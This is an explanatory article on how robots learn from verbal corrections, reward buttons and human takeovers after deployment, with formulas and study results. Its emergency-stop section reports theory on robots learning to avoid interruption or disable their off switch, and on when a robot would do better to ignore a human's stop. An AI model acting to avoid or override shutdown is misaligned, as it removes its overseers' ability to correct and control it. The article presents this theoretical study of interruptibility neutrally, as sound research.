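# How robots learn from verbal corrections after deployment

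## What is a verbal correction, and why would a robot need one after it leaves the factory?

A verbal correction is a spoken or typed sentence in which a person tells a robot, during or after an action, what was wrong or what to do instead. For example, a robot arm might be carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop on a cluttered table when its owner says, "Don't spill on the laptop!" *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) describes how researchers at MIT and New York University staged this scene with a simulated arm and a person who typed the correction.

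The owner's five-word correction doesn't specify a path, distance or speed, and it comes when the arm is already moving. Researchers have found several quite different ways to turn such a correction into changed behaviour. The owner will notice how they differ mostly the next day, when the laptop is on the table again.

### What the robot brings from the factory

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into its next action. In most of the robots discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights largely by imitation. In a method called behaviour cloning, an operator guides the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation), such as lifting a cup and setting it down, while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Training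 then adjusts the weights until the network produces similar commands when given similar images.

The most general policies today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a sentence as input and output robot movements. Examples include Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* and the π ("pi") series from the company Physical Intelligence. Engineers usually build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts. Many systems in this field also use a language model, a related network that works from text alone, to interpret what people say.

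Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual training objective of a VLA as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$ (images and joint positions), $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the short run of movements that followed in the recording, $D$ is the set of recordings, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. The goal of training is to find the weights that make the recorded movements most probable, given what the robot senses and the instruction.

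The formula has no term for damage. If the operators never carried a cup near a computer, nothing in training teaches the arm to go around one. If they did go around it, the recording includes the detour but not the reason for it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the paper behind the coffee scene, starts from the premise that demonstrations show a robot how to behave but not why.

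Robot makers have responded mainly by collecting more recordings, and more kinds of them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) draws on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement. For *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about five billion weights on demonstrations from many robots, videos of people doing chores, material from the web, and recordings of robots failing. They labelled the robot episodes for speed, quality and mistakes so that they could request the highest quality and no mistakes at run time.

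### Why the training does not cover every home

All this data does help. In September, Adcock (2026), the founder of the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The jobs included tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials and failed 44%, while a version without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Ai and colleagues describe a similar gap for π0.7, whose success rate is often above 90% on tasks from the training data but 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

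A change of layout alone can sometimes make a robot fail at a task it has learned. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) worked with a policy that picked up and placed objects correctly 95% of the time in the workspace where it had last trained. After they moved the robot's base, success fell to 10 out of 30 in each of two tests with the same object, and to 2 out of 30 with a new object. The arm still reached for the right object but missed the grasp.

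In real homes, several conditions change at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a test suite for VLAs, cites experiments in which a policy handled each change alone but failed when the changes were combined. Testing the combinations in advance is very hard, since ten kinds of lighting, ten tabletops and ten sorts of clutter already make a thousand. The commentary *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026) ("A little more patience for robots entering the home"), in the overseas edition of China's *People's Daily*, adds toys on the floor, passing pets and vague requests from some elderly people. It notes that even handing someone a cup of water involves recognition, grasping, avoiding obstacles and controlling force, and that a mistake in any of these can hurt somebody. Privacy also stops companies from recording in homes as much as they can in factories.

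Liu, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) that collecting enough data for perfect behaviour in every use is economically infeasible. Datasets have grown enormously in the three years since, but part of the problem doesn't depend on their size. One owner wants a cup kept well away from anything electronic, while another wants it carried low over the table so that a spill does less harm. Both are right about their own table, but only they know which they prefer, and the maker has no way of finding out.

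The owner also cannot count on the robot to correct its own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), four policies recovered from their own failures at rates ranging from 3% to 31%.

The makers' standard remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data. It needs less data than it used to, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. That is little work for a laboratory but a lot for a family that has just moved the kitchen table, and Kwon and colleagues call fine-tuning for every new setting costly. So a VLA usually runs frozen, which *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) defines as running with the same weights it had at the end of training. A person can still correct a frozen policy, but the correction has to change something other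 than its weights.

### What makes a sentence a correction

"Bring me coffee" is an instruction. It opens a task, and it makes sense to a robot that has been standing still all day. A correction replies to something the robot is doing or has just done, and without that behaviour it loses most of its meaning: "more to the left" presupposes a movement that did not go far enough left. The paper behind the coffee scene puts this into a small formula. The person watches the robot's actual path $\tau^k$ while imagining a better path $\tau^*$, and the correction $\ell^k$ comes out of the mismatch:

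$$\ell^k \sim P(\ell \mid \tau^*, \tau^k)$$

The robot has the owner's sentence and a record of its own path. From these, its software has to infer the path the owner imagined, or at least the part that matters.

Praise and blame also refer to what the robot has just done, but they leave out what should change. If the owner says "No!" when the robot brings coffee, the problem could be the height of the cup, the robot's speed, how close the cup came to the laptop, or the choice of drink. "Don't spill on the laptop!" is much more specific because it names an object and a harm, but it still leaves open how far the cup should stay from the laptop.

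To use the sentence, the software has to link "laptop" to one particular object in the camera image, "on" to a region of space above that object, and "don't spill" to some limit on tilt or distance. Linking words to the things, places, directions and amounts around the robot is called grounding. Grounding can fail while appearing to work. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a test on a policy named Fast-WAM. When the researchers added a sentence describing how the arm was drifting, the planned movement changed, as hoped. But it changed in the same direction when they added the opposite sentence, so the policy was reacting to the presence of a correction and not to its content. In the same experiments, merely rewording the instruction caused the policy to fail about half of its episodes.

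Verbal commands are much older than verbal corrections. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU used hand-written rules for grammar and meaning to carry out typed English commands about blocks in a simulated world. For decades, most voice-controlled robots worked in a similar way, running a programmed routine for each phrase in a fixed vocabulary and ignoring anything else. Researchers later trained policies on demonstrations paired with sentences, and from about 2022 they began to put language models between the person and the robot. In the work Liu and colleagues survey, some language models broke a request into small steps, some wrote code to control the robot, and one asked for clarification when the request was vague. Consumer robots have since begun to accept ordinary speech. In *Matic’s Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, Davis (2026) describes trying a robot vacuum that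 got voice control in August 2026. Its owner can give it instructions, in the sense used above, by asking for one rug to be vacuumed and another room mopped, or by pointing at the floor and saying "clean this". Google's Gemini model processes the sentence on a remote server.

### The five things a correction can alter

To have any effect, the owner's words must change the robot's current movement, a stored rule, the goal, the network's weights or the safety limits.

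The most direct effect of a correction is to change the robot's current movement. The arm swings wide of the laptop and puts the cup down, and the robot retains nothing from the correction afterward. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes systems in which a person's words change the arm's path while the task continues.

A stored rule lasts longer. It is a line of text or program code in a skill library, which the robot consults before it acts. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), a user interrupts to complain that the robot hit the table while moving. A language model rewrites the complaint as general guidance to stay at a safe height above the table, and the robot can apply that guidance to other objects and tasks. For the coffee arm, the rule might be "carry open drinks around electronics, not over them".

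Many robots choose a path by scoring the candidates with a reward function, a formula for how well behaviour matches what the person wants. The formula weighs features, measurable properties such as the length of the path or the distance to the laptop. If distance to the laptop is not among the features, a detour scores worse because it takes longer, so the arm will go straight over the keyboard. The owner's sentence can supply the missing feature, which changes the robot's goal. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) lists several studies that used language to revise a robot's cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed), alter its actions and goals, or update its policy.

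Updating the policy means fine-tuning it, with the correction as a source of training data. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a language model replace the movements just before the user's interruption with ones that fitted the user's words, and then trained the network on the result. After that, the robot's habit around laptops is stored in the network's weights, not in a separate note.

Safety limits constrain the robot without changing its policy. The robot's designers define a failure set, the situations the robot must never enter, and add a safety filter, a controller that overrides the policy only when the robot is about to lose its ability to avoid those situations. The correction adds "full cup above the laptop" to the failure set. The policy may still generate the short path across the keyboard, but the filter will block it each time. The survey includes work that updates these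 limits from spoken or typed feedback while the robot is running.

A designer can send one sentence to several of these places, for instance a detour now and a stored rule for tomorrow.

### Following a correction and learning it

An owner who sees the arm swing round the laptop cannot tell from that alone which of the five has changed, or whether the change will last until the next day. A robot follows a correction if it changes its behaviour in the case at hand, and learns it if it avoids the error later without being told. A household could test for learning by putting the laptop back in the same place the next morning and asking for coffee without repeating the correction. Putting a phone there instead would be a harder test.

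In 2023, Liu and colleagues distinguished between following a correction and learning from it. Language-guided robots at the time followed a correction but then repeated the error, so talking to them amounted to remote control by voice, and the person had to keep correcting them.

There are cases in between. After Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, a person wrote one sentence for each failing series of trials, and success with the same object rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. The person did not have to repeat the sentence, because the software replayed the correction on every trial of the series. The correction was a fixed nudge, added to the frozen policy's movements at a set moment. Kwon and colleagues write that "nothing is learned," so a new task or another move of the base requires a new sentence.

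The same words can also serve both purposes. Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that it asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that request, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, which is following (strictly, following instructions rather than corrections). After several such sessions, the engineers used the recorded sentences to fine-tune a second network that issues the steps itself. The robot then loaded the air fryer with nobody speaking. Across five tasks taught this way, Ai and colleagues found that it performed about as well as it had under live coaching.

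One good run after a correction is weak evidence that the correction changed the robot's behavior or that the robot learned from it. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* reports that when a frozen VLA ran three times from the same random seed without intervention, the outcomes disagreed for 39 to 60% of the seeds. An arm that keeps clear of the laptop after the owner speaks might therefore have done so on a second try anyway. To show that the correction made the difference, an experimenter needs many runs with it and as many without. To show learning, the experimenter needs to test the robot in later runs where nobody repeats the correction.

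## What can a person teach a robot with a button, and what not?

The owner of the coffee arm could also correct it without words. People were stopping robots with a red button, scoring their behaviour with a "good" or "bad" key, and taking over by remote control well before robots could make use of a sentence. A button can do some of the things a sentence can, and do them faster. Others take a great many presses or can't be done with a button at all.

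### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is usually a large red button that cuts power to the motors or brings them to a controlled halt. It bypasses the policy, so it still works when the policy fails. It needs no speech recognition, so noise from a running blender doesn't affect it, and no grounding, because a press has only one meaning. But it only stops the robot, so if an arm halts with a full cup above a keyboard, somebody still has to move the cup.

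The button changes only the current movement. When the owner releases it, a frozen policy carries on as before. If the robot is still learning, however, its software needs a way to treat the stop, and two well-known theoretical papers propose nearly opposite ones.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider robots that use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and shift their policy toward those that earn more reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the stop acted as a penalty for going out. A robot might also learn to disable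 the button.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating a stop as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, and not as an event in the world from which it should learn. Some standard learning rules nearly do this already. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$, and moves it toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum refers to the best next action, whatever the robot actually did next, so a forced halt does not lower the value of the action before it. A similar rule called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, forced halts included, and the stops drag its estimates down. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safe to interrupt in this sense, provided that the robot still gets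 to explore enough, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too.

The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from the press. That is fine in the warehouse, because Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers got the reward function right. But the owner of the coffee arm presses the button because the reward function lacks something, and an arm that learns nothing from the press will carry the next cup the same way.

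*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats the press as evidence about what the person wants. The robot doesn't know how much its planned action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. Suppose the arm's software gives the short path an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the arm waits and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.8. A robot whose goal is the owner's benefit therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. The paper proves that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

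The argument weakens if people press the switch by mistake. If the owner presses at random half the time, waiting is worth only 0.2, and the robot does better to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem: a robot that is too unsure of what the person wants defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

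Even if the owner is perfectly rational, a robot can learn from a press of its stop button only that its plan was worse than doing nothing. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a language model controlled a real robot that had to press an elevator call button. The model's instructions were to end the attempt if the operator asked it to stop or reported that it had pressed the wrong button. Both messages halt the robot, but only the report contains information it could use on another attempt.

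### Teaching with "good" and "bad"

A person can teach more with two keys than with one. Knox and Stone (2009) showed this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* with a method called TAMER. The person watches the learner and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The software builds a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts the score the person would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. It then picks the action with the highest predicted score.

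In Knox and Stone's experiments the model was a weighted sum of features. When the person gives a score $h$, the software changes the weights $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot \bar f)\,\bar f, \qquad \bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t$$

The bracket is the gap between the actual and predicted scores, and $\alpha$ sets how far each press moves the weights. The features $f_t$ describe the situation and action at time step $t$, and $c_t$ is that step's share of the credit. The weights stay the same without a press, since the person may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

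Because people react late, the software has to divide the credit for a button press among recent steps. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and they set $c_t$ to the probability that the press referred to step $t$. In one of their test tasks, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with a new action about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

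TAMER learned quickly but not to a very high level. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. One earlier learning method had needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs, given thousands of games, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The trainers did not need to be experts. On the hill task, the four without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

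TAMER's update treats each score as a fixed property of an action in a given situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people score that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a dog that walked straight through the green, some saw one that took a long detour, and the rest saw one that took the best path. In the last round every dog took the detour. The workers scored the change in the dog's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the detour averaged +9.8 for the dog that had walked through the green, −18.3 for the dog that had always taken the detour, and −10.8 for the dog that had taken the best path.

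In reinforcement learning, the quantity that behaves like this is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. It measures how much better action $a$ is than what the current policy $\pi$ achieves on average in the same situation. MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH, which takes each press as an estimate of the advantage and applies it directly to the policy:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

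The fraction is the direction in which to move the policy's weights $\theta$ to make the action taken $d$ steps ago more likely. The trace $e$ adds up these directions over time, multiplying older ones by $\lambda$ at every step. Positive feedback $f$ ("good") moves the weights along the trace, which makes the recent actions more likely, and negative feedback ("bad") does the opposite.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. To allow for reaction time, the software credited each press to movements starting six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. The effect of a +1 or −1 halved with about every half second further back. The effect of a +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence. The robot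 learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so a household would probably take longer.

On the same robot, TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but kept forgetting them. In one test, the trainer had taught it to stay still near a ball with a rapid burst of rewards. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because one reward was less than the model had predicted and the software lowered its score for staying. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally under three plausible styles of feedback, and they proposed a variant that provably converges under all three.

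### How people use a reward button

Both methods assume that people press the button to comment on something the robot has already done. People don't keep to this, even after reading instructions that explain it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse to send positive or negative messages, and could click on an object to show what a message was about. The experimenters described the messages as feedback in the instructions and told participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

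Fifteen of the 18 participants nonetheless rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. That makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next, but the learning software counted it as praise for whatever Sophie had just done. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, and most participants sent more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on negative messages because these had no visible effect.

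In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, which let users name the next action, as earlier trainers had wanted to do. With this second group of users, the robot learned significantly better on several measures.

### How much one press can carry

Suppose the coffee arm can carry the cup high or low, to the left or right of the laptop, and fast or slowly. That makes eight possible movements, and singling out one of them takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. The owner can supply all three at once by saying, "Low and slow, and go round the left." A press that means either good or bad carries at most one bit. The owner therefore needs at least three presses, and three are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining movements. The software could arrange that by asking "Low?", "Left?" and "Slow?"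 in turn, but the robot would then be using language, even though the owner only presses a button.

A robot that simply tries one movement after another gets less from each press. Its first attempt has a one-in-eight chance of being right, so the owner's verdict carries on average only

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

In the worst case, the owner presses "bad" seven times before only the right movement is left. The average is about 4.4 presses, each after another trip with a full cup. These numbers assume that the owner never presses the wrong button and that the right movement is among the eight. If it isn't, the owner can't add it by pressing buttons. A third button, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' work, helps only a little, raising the limit to about 1.6 bits per press.

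*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off in human-robot collaboration, where good/bad ratings are quick and take little effort but a robot needs more of them. Enough of them can correct a specific mistake. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot that often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up. They trained it on its own attempts, each labeled a success or a failure, with no human takeovers. After two rounds of 600 attempts, 1,200 in total, it succeeded 97% of the time. A person could give the same correction in two words, "collar up", but the robot would have to be able to act on them.

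A press also leaves out the reason, so the robot can't tell how widely the correction applies. After a "bad" over the laptop, it can't tell whether the arm should avoid laptops, all electronics, or that side of the table. Mooney, Niekum and Stone (2020) gave this as a reason to let teachers explain themselves in their project presentation *Improving Robot Learning from Feedback and Demonstration using Natural Language*, since learning from a few examples of feedback or demonstration can generalise badly. But Knox and Stone point out that a person can sometimes see that the robot did badly without being able to tell why, and then a button is easier to use than advice.

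Reaction delay is a smaller problem for learning than for safety. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. The TurtleBot makes between 6 and 24 decisions in that time, and spreading the credit across them handles the delay fairly well. But an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 to 40 centimetres before the person presses the button, and a later update can't undo a spilled coffee. The stop button in Liu and colleagues' 2023 system had a delay of one to two seconds. A spoken warning is rarely quicker, since the owner has to react and then finish the words.

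Buttons also require the trainer's attention. Sophie's trainers sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, and the rate rose over most of the session. COACH needs less feedback because silence doesn't change the policy, so the trainer can stop praising what the robot already does well. But someone still has to be watching when the mistake happens, because the software applies each press to the last few moments. A verbal correction can come hours later, as in "You went over the laptop this morning." A button on the robot's body also has to be within reach. That is easier to solve, because a handheld controller like the TurtleBot trainer's works from the sofa, although it can be misplaced.

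### Taking over the controls

A person who takes over also shows the robot what to do instead. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a typical procedure. A person watches the robot on a screen, presses a button to pause it, and steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls both position and orientation. When the person has corrected the problem, they let go and the policy resumes. The software now has a recording of what to do in the situation where the policy was failing.

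Most of the strongest recent results combine takeovers with the robot's own practice. Amin and colleagues trained a second network to predict how close the robot was to finishing its task, and used the predictions to label each recorded movement as better or worse than expected. They always labeled a person's movements during a takeover as better. They then trained the VLA on all the labeled movements and, at run time, prompted it to produce the better kind. For assembling cardboard boxes, they ran two rounds, each with 600 unassisted trials and 360 with takeovers, and the number of boxes finished per hour doubled. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled output and roughly halved failures.

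Amin and colleagues doubt that takeovers alone would have been enough. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts do it unevenly, and it does little for subtler qualities such as speed. The problem is worse with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment had to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled their hands back at first. A policy trained to copy the takeovers reproduced the hesitation and did worse than one trained without them. The researchers instead used software to assess which parts of each takeover helped. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

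Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, also avoid copying takeovers directly. Their software keeps a VLA frozen and trains a small network to adjust its movements. From past takeovers, it predicts how a person would correct each component of a movement, $\hat a_i$, and how much such corrections vary, $\sigma_i^2$. Training then aims to keep the adjusted movement $a$ within a limit $\varepsilon$:

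$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the number of components. The robot has to stay close to human corrections where they agree, because $\sigma_i^2$ is small there, but has room to find something better where they vary. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, the method averaged 91.2% success, against 38.8% for the original VLA and 57.5% for an earlier method that used takeovers less carefully. All the learning methods had the same amount of data, but the earlier method reached 96.7% on one task with about three times as much.

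The teaching still took a lot of human work. The intervention rate averaged 30.5%, and it was 65.3% for laying a cloth on a frame. Other researchers are trying to reduce this work. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than an established takeover method on five real tasks, and an 8.6% gain in average success. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of each takeover to adjust the reward, much as if the person had pressed "bad", and uses the person's movements as examples to learn from.

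The skill needed to take control of a robot remains an obstacle in a home. Even in simulation, *Q-OIL* (2026) limited participants to moving the gripper in three directions and opening or closing it, because full control made it harder to step in promptly and consistently. Knox and Stone noted in 2009 that some machines have too many moving parts for a simple control or need an expert operator, while almost anyone can judge the result. Like a factory demonstration, a takeover also records the detour round the laptop but not the reason for it.

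## How does a sentence change what the robot is doing now?

Speaking a correction is easier for the owner than taking over the arm, since it needs no headset or joystick and very little practice, but it requires more of the software. Before the arm's path can change, the software has to turn sound into text, recognize the text as a correction, connect it to the things on the table and change the motor commands, often while the arm is still moving.

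### From the microphone to the motors

When the owner of the coffee arm says, "No, go round the laptop," a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. Two of the robots described below use Whisper, a speech recognition network from OpenAI that can run on a computer next to the robot. If the recogniser outputs "desktop" instead of "laptop", every later step uses the wrong word.

The software then has to determine whether the owner was speaking to the robot. At present, much of this depends on how people behave around the robot. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses a conversation in which two people lowered their voices and turned toward each other when they didn't want a robot to respond. Someone who sees coffee about to land on a keyboard is unlikely to take these precautions.

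Even if the words are meant for the robot, they could be a new instruction rather than a correction to the current task. A robot that misses the "No" might finish its delivery over the keyboard and then make a separate trip round the laptop.

The software must next ground the sentence before it can change the motion. Here that includes choosing a side to pass on, since the owner didn't name one. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), the software in robots that people can interrupt usually stops or modifies the action in progress, then updates the plan. Designs differ mainly in where the words enter the control software.

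### When people correct their own instructions

Sometimes the robot has done exactly what the person said, but the person misspoke. If the person corrects themselves mid-sentence, as in "Get me the red, uhm, no, the blue box", the software can delete the false start before the robot acts. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder case, in which the correction is a new sentence and the robot may already be acting on the old one.

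One system looks for eleven expressions that often introduce a correction, including "no", "wait", "actually" and "oops". It then checks that the new sentence has a similar structure to the last instruction, which keeps the robot from treating "Wait for me to give you the block" as a correction.

When the software finds a correction, it stops the robot and works out which part of the instruction to replace. In one demonstration, a wheeled robot was driving to the "Alpha desk" to get a block when a person said, "Actually, use the Beta desk." The software labels each phrase by type, such as object or location. Because "the Beta desk" is a location, it replaced "the Alpha desk", and the rest of the instruction stayed the same. The robot turned, drove to the other desk and picked up a block there.

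A correction may require the robot to undo something it has already done. An arm that was assembling a meal had put a soda on the plate when the operator asked for a different meal. The software compared the facts about the plate with those the new meal required and found that the soda had to come off. It made "soda not on plate" a separate goal, and the arm removed the soda before starting on the new meal. When an operator asked for fries instead of grapes before the arm had reached the grapes, there was nothing to undo. The method assumes that the robot can reverse what it did, which it couldn't if it had broken a glass.

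Thierauf and colleagues tested whether people understand such corrections the same way the software does. They showed 30 people pictures with written instructions and asked them to click on the object or place meant. Of 1,080 answers, 997 (92%) matched the software's choice. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". The software went back to the starting point before moving up, but some people clicked elsewhere. The comparison involved no camera or microphone, so the 92% measures only how well the software interpreted written words. On the real robots, speech recognition sometimes failed.

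Substitution also fails when one change implies another. If the Beta desk holds a ball but no block, a robot told "Actually, use the Beta desk" will still look for a block.

### Changing the planner's costs

Some robots choose their movements with a planner, a program that searches for the path with the lowest total cost. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that turns a person's words into a new term in that cost.

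Suppose an arm has to reach for a spoon, and a cup stands close to its path. Before any correction, the cost of having the hand at position $s$ is

$$C_{\text{before}}(s) = |s-g| + C_{\text{base}}(s)$$

Here $g$ is the position of the spoon, $|s-g|$ is the distance to it, and $C_{\text{base}}$ penalises collisions and joint positions beyond the arm's limits. The robot treats the cup only as an obstacle, so the optimal path may pass a centimetre away from it.

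When the person says "stay away from the cup", a neural network takes in the sentence, a camera image and the position of the hand, and produces a cost for every point on the table. The planner adds this to the old cost:

$$C_{\text{after}}(s) = |s-g| + C_{\text{base}}(s) - |s-c|$$

where $c$ is the centre of the cup. The last term is the pattern that the researchers trained the network to produce for "stay away" sentences, apart from a rescaling to values between 0 and 255. The minus sign makes a position cheaper the farther it is from the cup.

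For example, one position might be 30 cm from the spoon and 5 cm from the cup, and another 36 cm from the spoon and 20 cm from the cup. Leaving out the base cost and the rescaling, their costs before the correction are 30 and 36, so the planner ranks the one near the cup first. After the correction, their costs are 25 and 16, and the ranking reverses. The correction makes the cost of positions near the cup higher relative to positions farther away, but does not forbid them. If every other route has an even higher cost, the arm will still pass close to the cup.

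A sentence can also name a place to go, as in "go to the left of the bottle". The network then outputs an additional mask that marks out a path to that place, and the planner sets aside its original goal until the hand is nearly there. A constraint such as "stay away from the cup" or "go slower" applies alongside the original goal for the rest of the task. The published algorithm starts each task with an empty list of constraints, so the owner would have to repeat the sentence for the next task.

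Sharma and colleagues tested the system on simulated tabletops, each with two objects, such as a bleach bottle and a can of Spam. Their planner looks only a short way ahead. In 6.4% of the problems it got stuck, typically because heading straight for the goal led it into a dead end behind an object. One correction raised the success rate on those problems from 0% to 81%, and a second raised it to 93%. Across all the problems, the success rate rose from 94% to 98% and then 99%.

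These figures show that a person's instructions can get a planner out of a dead end, but not that they can teach it a preference. The closest test of preferences is a set of trials in which the planner had only the sentence, with no goal coordinates. It succeeded 95% of the time with "stay away" sentences and every time with changes of speed. It did much worse when the sentence placed the goal relative to an object, succeeding 45% of the time with "left of" and 20% with "behind".

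The network had trained on only four objects. On a real arm, it handled 17 of 20 sentences with new wording, but only 4 of 10 new objects. It succeeded with a fork and a plate but failed with a banana and a book. With two identical objects on the table, it drew a path to each.

### Sharing control through a joystick

In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), the person stays in control of the movement and uses language to change what the controls do. The system is intended for people with limited mobility who steer a robot arm with a joystick on a wheelchair. A joystick has two axes, but the robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate around three. Users usually have to switch between modes that each control two of these six motions, which is slow and tiring.

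Their system, LILAC, computes the movement of the hand as

$$\hat a = B(s,\ell)\,z$$

where $z$ is the position of the joystick (two numbers) and $\hat a$ is the movement of the hand (six numbers). $B$ is a table of six rows and two columns, and each column says how the hand moves when the person pushes along one axis. A neural network recomputes $B$ from the current situation $s$ and the latest sentence $\ell$. To train it, the researchers had the network squeeze each recorded movement into two numbers and then reconstruct the original from them, so that the two numbers came to stand for the movements that mattered most in the task.

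After the instruction "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down moves the hand to the book, and pushing up or left moves the book toward the shelf. The gap on the shelf is only a few millimetres wider than the book, and these controls can't turn the book if it arrives at the wrong angle. If the user says "tilt down a little bit", the network computes a new $B$, and pushing left now tilts the hand. When the angle is right, the user presses a button to cancel the correction and restore the previous controls.

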